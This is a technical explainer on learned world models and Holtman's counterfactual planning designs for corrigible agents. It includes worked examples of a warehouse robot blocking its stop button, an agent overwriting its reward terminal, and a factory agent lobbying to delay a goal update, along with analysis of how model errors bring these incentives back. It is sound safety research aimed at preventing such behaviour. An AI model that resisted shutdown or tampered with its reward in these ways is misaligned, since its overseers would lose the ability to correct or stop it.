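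This goal has a depth of 201, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt. For an agent with δ = 0.2, the bound on the error is 0.034. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the bound is 0.095, but it falls below 0.01 if the agent maintains that relative success rate at a depth of 20,001. Even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, provided that it fails no more often than the bound allows.

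Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth the agents could handle. This is encouraging, but 20 states is very few compared with the warehouse robot's 4,000.

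Richens and colleagues argue that any general agent must learn a world model, contrary to Brooks's hope. The theorem does not cover some agents, including those that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. To choose between two actions, it needs to know only which is more likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether their success rates were 90% and 60% or 20% and 10%. A robot like Brooks's may need only this ranking of actions.

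An agent can also remain ignorant of rare events, which include many of the events that matter most for safety. Suppose a shelf has a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing when the robot passes. At a depth of 201 and δ = 0.2, the bound allows an error of about 0.0035, more than three times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the collapse as impossible.

Richens and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for agents that see only part of the state. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended it to these agents and to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The examiner can ask the agent to choose between a goal of consecutive successes and one of consecutive failures.

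The extension is less surprising than it sounds, because an agent that moves at random will eventually make its hundred attempts even if it cannot see where it is. It therefore uses its knowledge only for the first choice. The goal does not penalise slowness, and Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. The goals must also refer to the true states, because an agent can be optimal for goals about observations without knowing the world behind them. In the extreme case, where the sensor always gives the same reading, the agent doesn't need to learn anything. Similarly, a robot judged by its scanner's signal may need to know less about where the parcels are.

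Richens and colleagues point out that even a perfect transition function almost never determines which of two variables at the same moment affects the other, because it gives only the probability of the next state as a whole. An agent can therefore pursue any goal in the warehouse as it stands without knowing whether congestion causes slowness within a time step, but it would need to know this to cope with a new speed limit.

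### Accurate predictions from the wrong model

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues tested whether networks learn such structure from ordinary prediction. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on taxi routes. If two routes end at the same junction, the same turns are legal from there on, so a network with the right street map should treat them alike. A network trained on random routes scored 100% on this test when the researchers checked only the next turn, but 50% when they checked longer continuations.

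They also tested networks that play Othello, a board game played with discs on a 64-square grid. When they replaced a network's chosen moves with other legal ones, a network trained on computer-generated games still produced near-perfect games, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most legal positions, so the second network had probably seen few positions like those it faced in the test.

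Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned to planets. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

F ∝ m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r²

Here m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Vafa and his colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation.

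They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average. They then trained the network a little further to predict forces, reasoning that it would need only a few examples if it already contained Newton's law. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

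They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. Five samples of simulated galaxies gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they applied the same search to a model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. The differing formulas show that the network's predictions follow no single law. They are probably not rules that the network uses, because the search returns a formula even when the predictions are erratic.

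The Othello results in the same paper suggest that networks learn the distinctions that matter for their training task and can miss others. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict the next move and trained it further to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. Predicting the next move requires only enough of the board to tell which moves are legal, so, as with MuZero, the original training did not reward keeping other distinctions.

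### A rebuttal from 2026

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the original network received its data. Vafa and his colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly: the best linear match between its learned codes and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without a reliable measure of distance, the network could not work out the gravitational force, which depends on distance.

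Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as plain numbers, but this let small errors grow from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed that. The networks then predicted orbits well, but one that looked at 100 past positions still learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's forces. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal values with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

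The result reversed when the researchers let the network see only the planet's two latest positions. They could then read the force from the network with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. They chose two positions because, in Newton's mechanics, a planet's present and previous positions are enough to determine the next one when the time step is small.

This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to compute gravitational forces, but it doesn't show that a network will do so without help. Restricting the network to two positions removes every arrow from the more distant past to the next position, which is the kind of structure a programmer specifies by drawing a graph. Nobody would have chosen that restriction by comparing accuracy, because the networks with longer histories made better predictions. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover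 the law of gravity, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

The new task was also easier in some respects. Liu and colleagues simulated only planets circling suns of the same mass, so the network had to learn how the force varies with distance but not with mass. They also did not repeat the original test, which trained the network further on a few examples of forces. Their network contains a representation of the force, but nobody has shown that it would use this representation on a new problem.

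### Competence and visibility

The theorems and the experiments are compatible because both theorems assume an agent that is already competent across many goals or many changes, while the failing networks were competent at one task. The orbit network takes no actions, and its R² of 0.9999 on positions doesn't limit its regret on new tasks, where it did badly. The championship Othello network failed as soon as someone changed its moves, so it doesn't meet the theorems' conditions either.

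Accurate predictions on old logs are therefore weak evidence that a robot's model has the right arrows. Low regret under many changes would be much stronger evidence. But the first theorem requires low regret under changes to every variable, and in a warehouse that would include disabling the stop button, which nobody would want to try on a working robot. Simulated tests are safer, but somebody has to write the simulator, and if its arrows are wrong, the robot will pass the tests by learning those wrong arrows.

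Even if a network has learned the right structure, a programmer may not be able to find it. The proofs reconstruct a model from the agent's decisions, but they don't show where the network stores it or, as Richens and colleagues note, whether the agent uses it to plan. The reconstruction also assumes that the examiner can state goals in terms of the environment's true states, so it takes the list of states as given.

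To look inside a network, researchers train a simple model, called a *probe*, to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal values. Liu and colleagues found the forces and the ellipses this way, and they acknowledge that they had to know what to look for, which they knew from centuries of physics. Vafa and colleagues point out that in Othello, probes give different results depending on whether the researcher describes the board in the usual way or inverts it according to whose turn it is. Both descriptions contain the same information, but a researcher who tried only one could easily misjudge what the network had learned.

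A network can also represent something without using it for every task. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which researchers altered an Othello network's internal record of the board. The network's predicted moves changed to match, so it evidently used that record to predict them. But the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested made little use of the board when they learned new tasks.

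This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to control how a robot responds to its stop button. A programmer who draws the causal graph by hand adds the button as a variable and can see its arrows. With a trained network, someone would first have to find what represents the button, then make sure it kept its meaning as training continued.

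## How does an agent plan with a hand-drawn causal graph and a learned function inside it?

Holtman proposes a design called *counterfactual planning*, which can be used even if the programmer can't find where a trained network represents the stop button. The programmer draws the causal graph in which the agent plans, and learning supplies only a function that predicts how the environment changes from one moment to the next. The programmer can then change how the button affects the agent's plans by moving arrows in the graph, without changing the learned function.

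### Two worlds and one loop

Holtman describes each agent with two graphs. One shows the *learning world*, where the agent acts and collects data. For a working robot, this is the real world. The other shows the *planning world*, a model inside the agent's computer that the agent uses to work out what to do. Earlier safety researchers who used such graphs drew the whole agent in a single diagram, which hid the differences between the two worlds.

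The learning world has a true transition function, S, which nobody needs to know. The learning system produces an approximation of it, L, where L(s′, s, a) is the predicted probability of state s′ after action a in state s. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. It performs an action in the learning world, and the environment moves to a new state according to S.
2. It adds the old state, the action and the new state to its record of observations.
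3. The learning system fits L to the record.
4. The agent builds a fresh planning world, which starts from the present state and uses L for every later change.
5. It searches the planning world for the best *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. The policy's action for the present state is the one it performs next.

The agent carries out only the first action of its plan before it plans again, so if a wheel slips, the next plan starts from the cell where the robot really is. Engineers can fill the record beforehand with data from earlier training runs or a simulator.

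The graph of the planning world has a state, an action and a reward for each time step. The policy computes the action from the state, L computes the next state from the state and the action, and the reward function scores the change. As in the dice game, the probability of a whole run is a product, here with one factor per step:

P(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, …) = L(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>) · L(s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) · L(s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>) · …

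The programmer writes the arrows, the reward function and the discount factor. This *macro-level structure* stays the same however much the agent learns. L can be as complicated as the environment requires. It could be a neural network with billions of parameters that tracks every shelf and person in the warehouse, but all of that detail is inside the state nodes.

Holtman calls a learning system reasonable if L eventually approximates S well enough. Engineers choose the test for each application, such as a minimum score on a benchmark that compares L with S. The test does not measure reward. Researchers more often judge an agent by how close it comes to the highest possible reward, and by that standard an agent that lets people switch it off looks like a failure. Because Holtman's definition separates accurate learning from high reward, engineers can ask for an agent that learns its environment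 well and still lets people switch it off.

Real agents need two additions. The agent can sometimes act at random to learn about actions that its current plan would never include. And since a robot rarely observes its whole state, the planning world can start from a set of possible states, each with an estimated probability.

### The factual planner and the short-horizon planner

The *factual planner*, the ordinary case, uses a planning world with the same structure as the learning world, so its predictions are as good as L allows. If L equalled S, this agent would be optimal for whatever reward function the programmer had written. That is dangerous when the reward function is slightly wrong, and Holtman is mainly concerned with agents that competently pursue such a goal.

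A *counterfactual planner* uses a planning world that is deliberately different from the learning world. The simplest one is the *short-horizon planner*, whose graph ends after N steps. The agent keeps running after that, and at every step it plans N steps ahead.

Suppose the warehouse robot delivers a parcel every 10 steps. Rearranging the shelves would take 50 steps without any deliveries, after which the robot could deliver a parcel every 5 steps. A planner that looks 200 steps ahead predicts 30 parcels if it rearranges the shelves and 20 if it doesn't. A planner that looks 80 steps ahead predicts 6 parcels if it rearranges them and 8 if it doesn't, so it leaves them alone. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never starts rearranging, however long it runs.

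Holtman limits the planner's horizon to N steps for safety, though engineers often limit it to save computing time. The agent won't invest in new capabilities that pay off only after N steps, which makes its actions easier for people to interpret. Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect. If people had to fight the agent, they could also exploit its short-sightedness. However, the limit doesn't prevent harmful plans that pay off within N steps.

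### The stop-button agent

The *stop-button agent* has an extra variable in its learning world, a mode that is either "go" or "stop". In "go" mode, the agent performs the best action from its planning world. In "stop" mode, it does nothing. The mode changes permanently to "stop" if any of three conditions holds:

- Someone has pressed the stop button.
- The agent has run for longer than a fixed time, which covers the case where nobody is able to press the button.
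- The agent's expected score in the planning world exceeds a fixed limit. Holtman treats this score as a measure of the agent's power, whether the power comes from intelligence or from resources. The limit is meant to stop an agent whose abilities grow too fast for people to supervise.

The planning world has no mode variable. Its graph is the same one the factual planner uses, but it is now false because it leaves out a mechanism that exists in the learning world. L can still predict that someone will press the button, but in the planning world the agent continues to act after the press.

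Suppose the robot has ten steps left in its shift and can deliver one parcel, worth 10 points, per step. L predicts that someone will press the button after the fourth step, unless the robot first spends a step pushing a shelf in front of the button. Without discounting, the two plans score as follows.

| Plan | If the planning world includes the stop | If the planning world leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
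| Deliver parcels from the start | 40 | 100 |
| Block the button, then deliver | 90 | 90 |

The robot blocks the button when it plans with the accurate graph. Planning with the false one, it predicts that blocking the button would only waste a step, so it delivers parcels from the start. After four deliveries someone presses the button and the robot stops, having earned 40 points instead of the 100 it predicted.

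Holtman argues that greater intelligence would not lead the agent to treat the button as an obstacle to its goal, because the reward function scores events in the planning world, where the button stops nothing. In the learning world, the agent only carries out the actions chosen in the planning world, or takes no action in "stop" mode. This argument is correct for the agent as specified, and better learning doesn't change it, because learning can alter L but cannot add a mode variable to the graph. The agent can still have other incentives to interfere with the button inside the planning world, for instance if blocking it helps the robot in some other way.

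L could also learn the wrong effect of the button from the record. The button changes which actions the agent sends out, while L is supposed to describe how the environment responds to each action. But the agent always does nothing after a press, so the record has no example of a robot driving east with its button down, and L must extrapolate from moves made before the press. A learner could fit the record just as well by predicting that a pressed button locks the wheels, and its planning world would then give the robot a reason to block the button again.

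### The reward-terminal agent

A stop button is a crude way to correct a mistaken goal. Holtman also designed an agent whose owners can replace its reward function through an input terminal while it runs. In his example, the owners want to maximise human happiness, and their first reward function counts smiling people. When the agent finds a loophole, they upload a new function that doesn't count anyone who has taken a smile-inducing drug.

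The graph for this agent splits each state into two parts. One is the signal from the terminal, which contains the current reward function. The other is the rest of the environment, including the people and the physical terminal. The learning system fits a separate prediction function for each part.

In the factual version, the planning world copies this arrangement. At each step, the agent computes its reward with the function it predicts the terminal will contain at that step. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 clips, which leaves the terminal unchanged, or spend the step typing in a function that always returns 10<sup>10000</sup>. Typing produces no clips, so the reward is 0 at that step and 10<sup>10000</sup> at the next.

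With a discount factor of 0.9, making clips in both steps is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Rewriting the function is worth 0.9 × 10<sup>10000</sup>, so the factual planner rewrites it. Guarding the terminal wouldn't help much, because Holtman points out that the reward is so large that the agent would fight the guards even with only a 1% chance of winning.

The programmer builds the safer version by changing some arrows in the planning world. In the factual graph, the reward at each step depends on the signal at that step. The programmer reroutes those arrows so that every reward depends on the signal at step 0, when the plan begins, and deletes the arrows from the signals to the agent's actions. In the planning world, the agent can still type a new function into the terminal, and the terminal will contain it one step later, but the planner keeps using the old function to compute the reward.

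| Planning world | First action | Reward now | Reward next step | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Make clips | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Factual | Rewrite the function | 0 | 10<sup>10000</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>9999</sup> |
| Rerouted | Make clips | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Rerouted | Rewrite the function | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The agent now makes clips from the start instead of rewriting the function. If it rewrote the function first, the most it could do in the next step would be to make 10 clips, worth 10 under the old function, so it would lose a step of production for no gain.

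The owners can still change the agent's goal, because the agent builds a new planning world at every step. Suppose they upload a new function at step 50. Until then, every plan assumes that the old function will apply forever, even if the learning system predicts the upload correctly. From step 50 on, the new function is the initial signal, and every plan assumes that it will apply forever.

Since the future signals no longer affect any reward or action, the programmer can leave them out of the planning world. The learning system then doesn't need to predict what people will upload. Holtman gives this compact version as an equivalent way to specify the agent.

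### Moving arrows without reading L

Holtman turns the construction into a general procedure for making an agent indifferent to a chosen variable, meaning that its expected score doesn't depend on what happens to that variable:

1. Draw the learning world, including the record of observations.
2. Draw a planning world that copies the environment, and mark the agent's decisions and rewards.
3. Find every path of arrows that runs from a decision through the chosen variable to a reward, and break it by deleting or rerouting arrows.
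4. Write down how the agent uses the two graphs to choose its actions.

Such an edit always exists, because the programmer can delete all the rewards, but that would make the agent indifferent to everything and therefore useless. It takes skill to choose an edit that removes the unwanted incentive and leaves the agent able to do its job. In the clip example, the rerouted graph still rewards every clip.

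Holtman (2021) presented the method to AI safety researchers in *Counterfactual Planning*, a series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Byrnes agreed that blocking the right node would work, but he didn't see how anyone could reliably find it in a learned model. If someone deleted the node for "I get turned off", the machine might relearn it, or it might already have four unconnected ways of representing the same idea.

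The stop-button agent avoids this search because the programmer doesn't delete anything from L. L may represent the button in four ways or a hundred, and it may predict presses perfectly. The programmer controls whether a press changes the agent's ability to act in the planning world through an arrow outside L, and so needs to know only L's inputs and outputs.

The reward function must still be able to score a predicted state, so Holtman requires the designer of the learning system to supply a function that extracts predicted sensor readings, such as the count from a paperclip sensor. Otherwise, the state can be almost a black box. An internal state like MuZero's, which has no variable for the white queen, would be acceptable if its designer could extract the readings and they kept their intended meaning.

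More readable models would allow other kinds of editing. For example, if the state were a list of physical objects with their positions, a programmer could add a barrier around the agent's computer in the planning world instead of building a real one. The agent would then plan as if the barrier were there. Holtman also discusses this option, but it requires the kind of access to the learned model that Byrnes doubted anyone would have.

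### Why plan in a false world?

More data can't restore a missing arrow, which is an advantage here. A graph in which the stop button does nothing is false as a description of the warehouse, but it can be a good specification of how the robot should choose its actions. A company might similarly tell a project team to plan as though nobody will cancel the project, which leaves the team no reason to spend its budget on lobbying managers.

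Holtman applies the same idea to an oracle, a system that answers questions about the future by displaying text on a screen. If the system's only goal is to be right, it may choose an answer that comes true because people read it. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail could cause customers to withdraw their money. Holtman's oracle plans in a world where people always see a blank screen. It scores each possible answer by how well the answer describes what happens in that world, so an answer's effect on its readers cannot raise its score.

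The further the programmer moves the planning world from the real one, the more the learned function L must predict situations that the agent has never observed. In the oracle, L has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but the system always displays an answer in the learning world, so it has no record of this. An earlier oracle design solved the problem by occasionally hiding the answer from its users. Holtman suggests that the learning system could also use occasions when people saw an answer to an unrelated question, since that told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

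### Simulated car factories

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* specifies these agents but reports no experiments with them. The closest evidence comes from Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, which simulates a forerunner of the reward-terminal agent. The forerunner has no second graph. Instead, when people upload a new reward function, the agent receives a one-off compensation:

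compensation = expected future score under the old function − expected future score under the new one

The agent therefore neither gains nor loses from the change. Holtman says the two constructions produce exactly the same behaviour, but that the graph makes it much easier to see why.

In the simulation, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. It can build ten cars per step, and at first a petrol car earns 2 points and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people upload a function that penalises petrol cars. The agent can delay this update by lobbying, but it gives up one petrol car for each step it lobbies. An agent without compensation earns 20 points from a step of petrol production before the update and 10 from a step of electric production after it. If each lobbying step delays the update by half a step, two of them delay it by a full step, so the agent gives up 4 points and gains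 10.

That agent lobbied at every level of lobbying power above zero, and at high levels the people never made the update. The agent with compensation never lobbied in this factory. In a second simulated factory, where people would sabotage the petrol machinery if an update seemed to have no effect, even the agent with compensation lobbied at some intermediate levels, so compensation had not removed every reason to interfere.

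Holtman also used the factory to show how planning in a false world can make an agent lose production. In one version, the agent had a single chance to stop production and build machinery that would raise output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. When the chance came at the sixth step, just before the update, the agent with compensation took it and never used the new machinery. Agents without compensation invested only if they could make up the lost production before the update.

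In another version, the electric-car machinery would break at step 10 unless the factory paused for maintenance at step 3. Before the update, the agent with compensation planned to make petrol cars forever, so it skipped the maintenance. After the update it switched to electric cars, the machinery broke, and the factory stood idle. Holtman calls this *bureaucratic blindness* and compares it to a government office that keeps granting a subsidy under the old rules until the day they change. He got the agent to do the maintenance by adding a penalty of 10,000 points for losing the ability to make electric cars. This fix works if the programmer can foresee which abilities people will want later.

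In all these runs the agent knew the rules of its toy world perfectly, so the runs test the effect of the deliberate misprediction, but not whether that effect persists when a learned L makes errors. Holtman defined a version that learns, and proved that it is indifferent to future signals from the moment someone switches it on. The proof doesn't require accurate learning, because the indifference comes from the hand-written structure. But it doesn't show that the agent would be useful or otherwise safe while L was inaccurate.

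A brief literature search found no later implementation of the reward-terminal or stop-button agent with a learned L, though one may exist. The similarly named *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) relies on accurate counterfactuals, whereas Holtman's planning worlds are deliberately inaccurate. Its models use the observed result of an attempt to infer which command would have succeeded in the same event, such as the heading that would have brought a boat to its mooring in the current it met. The chosen commands succeeded in 35–69% of replayed events, compared with 9–25% for an ordinary predictor built on the same trained networks.

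Holtman expects that engineers could build any of his planners by modifying an existing reinforcement learning system that learns a model and plans with it. A first test could therefore be small, and could use the car factory if the agent had to learn from its own record how the factory and the people in it behave.

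## What does the hand-drawn graph guarantee about the agent's incentives?

In the clip example, a toy world with two actions, rerouting a few arrows removed the agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function. A rule about paths in the graph extends this result to any environment and any learned function L, but only for variables that have their own node. The stop button doesn't have its own node, so the stop-button agent also needs a nearly correct L.

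### Indifference and the path rule

Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to a variable X in the planning world if replacing X's structural function with any other would leave the agent's expected score unchanged. The replacement might hold X at a single value or set it at random.

The path rule lets a programmer check the agent's incentives by looking at the graph's arrows. If the agent's decisions can affect X but no path of arrows runs from a decision through X to a reward, the agent is indifferent to X.

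Holtman calls the rule almost a tautology. Arrows already lead from a decision to X, so any path from X to a reward would complete a forbidden path. X must therefore be a dead end as far as the score is concerned. For example, suppose an action a affects both the number of clips, r, and the terminal's signal, x, and the signal affects neither the clips nor how the agent counts them. The expected score adds up r · P(r | a) · P(x | a) over all combinations of r and x, and this sum splits into two brackets:

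expected score = ( Σ<sub>r</sub> r · P(r | a) ) · ( Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x | a) )

The probabilities in the second bracket add up to 1 under the original function and under any replacement, so the signal drops out. This is true for every plan, so replacing the function doesn't change which plan is best.

A forbidden path can also run through a later decision. If the agent could read tomorrow's signal before choosing tomorrow's action, the signal would affect the action, which would affect the reward. So Holtman deleted the arrows from the signals to the actions as well as rerouting the arrows to the rewards.

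The condition that decisions can affect X matters too. Tomorrow's parcel arrivals affect the warehouse robot's score, but no path runs from a decision through the arrivals because the robot can't influence them. The robot is still not indifferent to them, since its expected score changes when they do. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticised earlier definitions for overstating the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

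*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the detailed proofs. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for decisions and for the agent's score. Holtman's planning worlds are diagrams of this kind, extended to many actions. Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when an agent can influence its score through a particular variable.

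One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. Posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect clicks. Suppose a polarising post gets a click 30% of the time, but would get one only 20% of the time if the user had the opinions that a neutral post would have left them with. The difference of 10 percentage points comes entirely from the changed opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

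Everitt and colleagues prove that if a graph has one decision and no path runs from it through X to the score, no choice of structural functions can create such an incentive on X. If there is such a path, at least one choice can. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a similar result about what an agent intends, and shows how to find such functions by making the score depend entirely on X and X depend only on the decision.

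A path therefore shows only that an incentive may exist. If people clicked on posts at the same rate whatever their opinions, the system would gain nothing from changing those opinions, even though the graph has an arrow from opinions to clicks. The absence of a path is a much stronger result, which is why Holtman builds his agents around it.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the variable. If two plans score the same and one alters the terminal's signal, the agent might choose either. In the clip example, the agent stayed away from the terminal only because it would have lost a step of production.

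### With any L, or only with a good one

The arithmetic behind the path rule relies only on probabilities adding up to 1, so the reward-terminal agent would be indifferent to its future signals even if L were a neural network with random weights.

In his 2020 paper, Holtman compares two worlds that differ only in who or what controls the future signals, and states the property as the agent taking the same action in both. In the version that learns, the function that predicts the rest of the environment doesn't take the signal as an input, so the planning model treats the two as separate even if they affect each other in reality. The result also holds under random exploration, provided the agent draws the same random numbers in both worlds.

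Holtman contrasts this guarantee about the signal, which holds even before the robot has learned what its movements do, with a rule such as "never break a vase". A robot that has just started learning doesn't yet know which movements break vases, so nobody can guarantee that it will obey the rule from the moment it is switched on.

The stop-button agent differs because its button is part of the state node, along with the shelves and parcels. That node lies on a path from the actions to the rewards, so the path rule doesn't apply to the button. The programmer has left the "stop" mode out of the planning world, but L still determines what happens in that world after a press.

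Holtman accepts that he can prove the absence of a direct incentive only if L equals S. A *direct incentive* is a reason to influence something because the score depends on it through the structure of the planning model itself. In his discussion with Byrnes, he gave an example of an L that would create one:

L(s′, s, a) = ½ S(s′, s, a) + ½ S(s′, s, M(s))

Here M(s) is what the real agent would do in state s. After a press, it would do nothing. Half of the probability depends on the planned action and half on M(s), so learning has put part of the stop mechanism back into the planning world.

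In the ten-step shift from the previous section, each delivery earns 10 points, and the press comes after the fourth step unless the robot blocks the button. Before the press, the real robot carries out its plan, so the two halves of L agree. After the press, each of the six remaining steps has only a 50% chance of a delivery. In the planning world, delivering from the start is now worth 40 + 6 × 5 = 70 points, while blocking the button first is still worth 90, so the robot blocks the button.

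A much smaller error would still lead the robot to block the button. If the weight on M(s) is w instead of one half, delivering from the start is worth 100 − 60w, so the robot blocks the button whenever w is more than 1/6. In a shift of 1,004 steps, with 1,000 left after the press, the threshold falls to 1/1,000, because blocking still means delivering only one parcel fewer, while the predicted loss from the press grows with every step that follows it.

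L therefore has to be accurate about moves after a press, which are missing from the robot's record. Holtman's full standard for a reasonable learner compares L with S for every state and action, so a perfect score on the robot's past observations doesn't show that L meets it.

### What the proof leaves out

Even the guarantee that holds for every L covers only one variable, which in the reward-terminal agent is the digital signal that reaches the agent's computer. The terminal, including its casing and wiring, is part of the rest of the environment, which is still on a path to the rewards. An agent indifferent to the signal could still take the terminal apart for spare parts or turn it into paperclips.

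Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of spare parts and scrap metal closer by, so that dismantling the terminal is never the easiest way to get materials. This is sensible, but it works only if L correctly predicts where the parts are and how hard they are to fetch, so it belongs with the guarantees that need a good L.

More generally, the agent's goal may make control over a button or terminal useful for some further purpose. Removing the direct incentive does not remove this *indirect incentive*.

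The proof also assumes that the agent computes its actions as the programmer specified. Finding the exact best policy usually takes too long, so a real agent would have to approximate it. Suppose engineers speed up the search with a network that proposes promising actions, as AlphaZero's designers did. If they train this network on the points the robot earned in the real warehouse, it may learn that deliveries end when someone presses the button. It could then propose blocking the button, although the planning world contains no reason to do so. Training the network on scores from the planning world would avoid this.

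The computer also has to keep working. Holtman calls the computer in his proofs "Platonic", meaning it is a mathematical object outside the changing part of the world and nothing can damage it. If a real computer loses power or is damaged, the proof no longer applies. He proposes an emergency power supply and a monitored zone around the computer, with a penalty in the reward function if the agent enters the zone. The penalty deters the agent only if L predicts that the sensors will detect the agent.

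### How prediction errors add up

Most people who use a warehouse robot also want to know how many parcels it will deliver, which they can't work out from the path rule. The standard tool for such questions is the *simulation lemma*, which bounds the difference between a policy's expected score in a model and its expected score in reality.

Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest *total variation* distance between L and S, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of next states. The worst case over all states and actions counts. For any fixed policy, the lemma states:

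|score predicted with L − true score| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice for different reasons. It is the highest possible score, so it limits the damage if the model sends the robot to the wrong state permanently. It is also roughly the number of steps that matter to the score, and the model can make a new error at each of them. With γ = 0.99, both numbers are 100. If ε is 0.001, the score can be off by at most 9.9 points out of 100. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 99 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

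That second figure exaggerates the danger, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. The usual proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step. After 200 steps with ε = 0.01 it has misplaced 200% of the probability, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after 200 steps at least 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%, is left. Their limit, for a model with the correct rewards, is:

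|score predicted with L − true score| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

No smaller limit is possible, because some models are wrong by exactly this amount. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and never breaks down, but L gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. With γ = 0.99, the true score is 100 and the predicted score is about 50.3.

An agent that plans with L can lose more, because it may choose the wrong policy. Lobel and Parr show that the loss is at most twice their limit, because the agent can both overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one.

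| γ | ε | Highest possible score | Usual limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit | Limit on the loss from planning with L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.65 |

With γ = 0.99, a model that is 99% right at every step guarantees almost nothing about the plans an agent makes with it. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most about a sixth of the highest possible score by using the same model. Holtman recommends looking less far ahead for other reasons, but it also makes a guarantee about outcomes easier to get.

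The lemma also gives a rough idea of how accurate L must be for the stop-button agent. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step in an endless shift, γ is 0.99, and blocking the button takes one step without a delivery. If L were perfect, delivering straight away would be worth 100 in the planning world and blocking the button first would be worth at most 99. The robot can prefer blocking only if errors in L make at least one of these scores wrong by half a point or more. By Lobel and Parr's formula, this can't happen if ε is below about 0.00005. A less accurate L might also be safe, since its errors may have nothing to do with the button, but the lemma wouldn't prove it.

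Engineers can rarely measure the worst-case ε, but they can measure the average error on recorded data. A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from this average and adds a term for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy under evaluation. The term is small if the robot keeps acting as it did when the data was collected, but a planner searches for better actions, which may lead the robot into situations the data doesn't cover. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better proofs can't shrink the limit, so further progress has to come from training models differently.

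### When the graph is only a theory

Holtman's programmer draws the planning graph and then builds an agent that computes with it, so the graph is a specification. Safety researchers also draw such graphs for systems that others have trained, but those graphs are theories and can be wrong. If an analyst of the recommendation system leaves out the arrow from posts to opinions, the analyst applying the path rule will find no incentive to change opinions. The real system may still learn to change them, because doing so brings clicks.

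Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that researchers often assume a causal model of an agent without much justification, and that mistakes in the model carry over into the safety analysis. They propose testing the graph by experiment, and they define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

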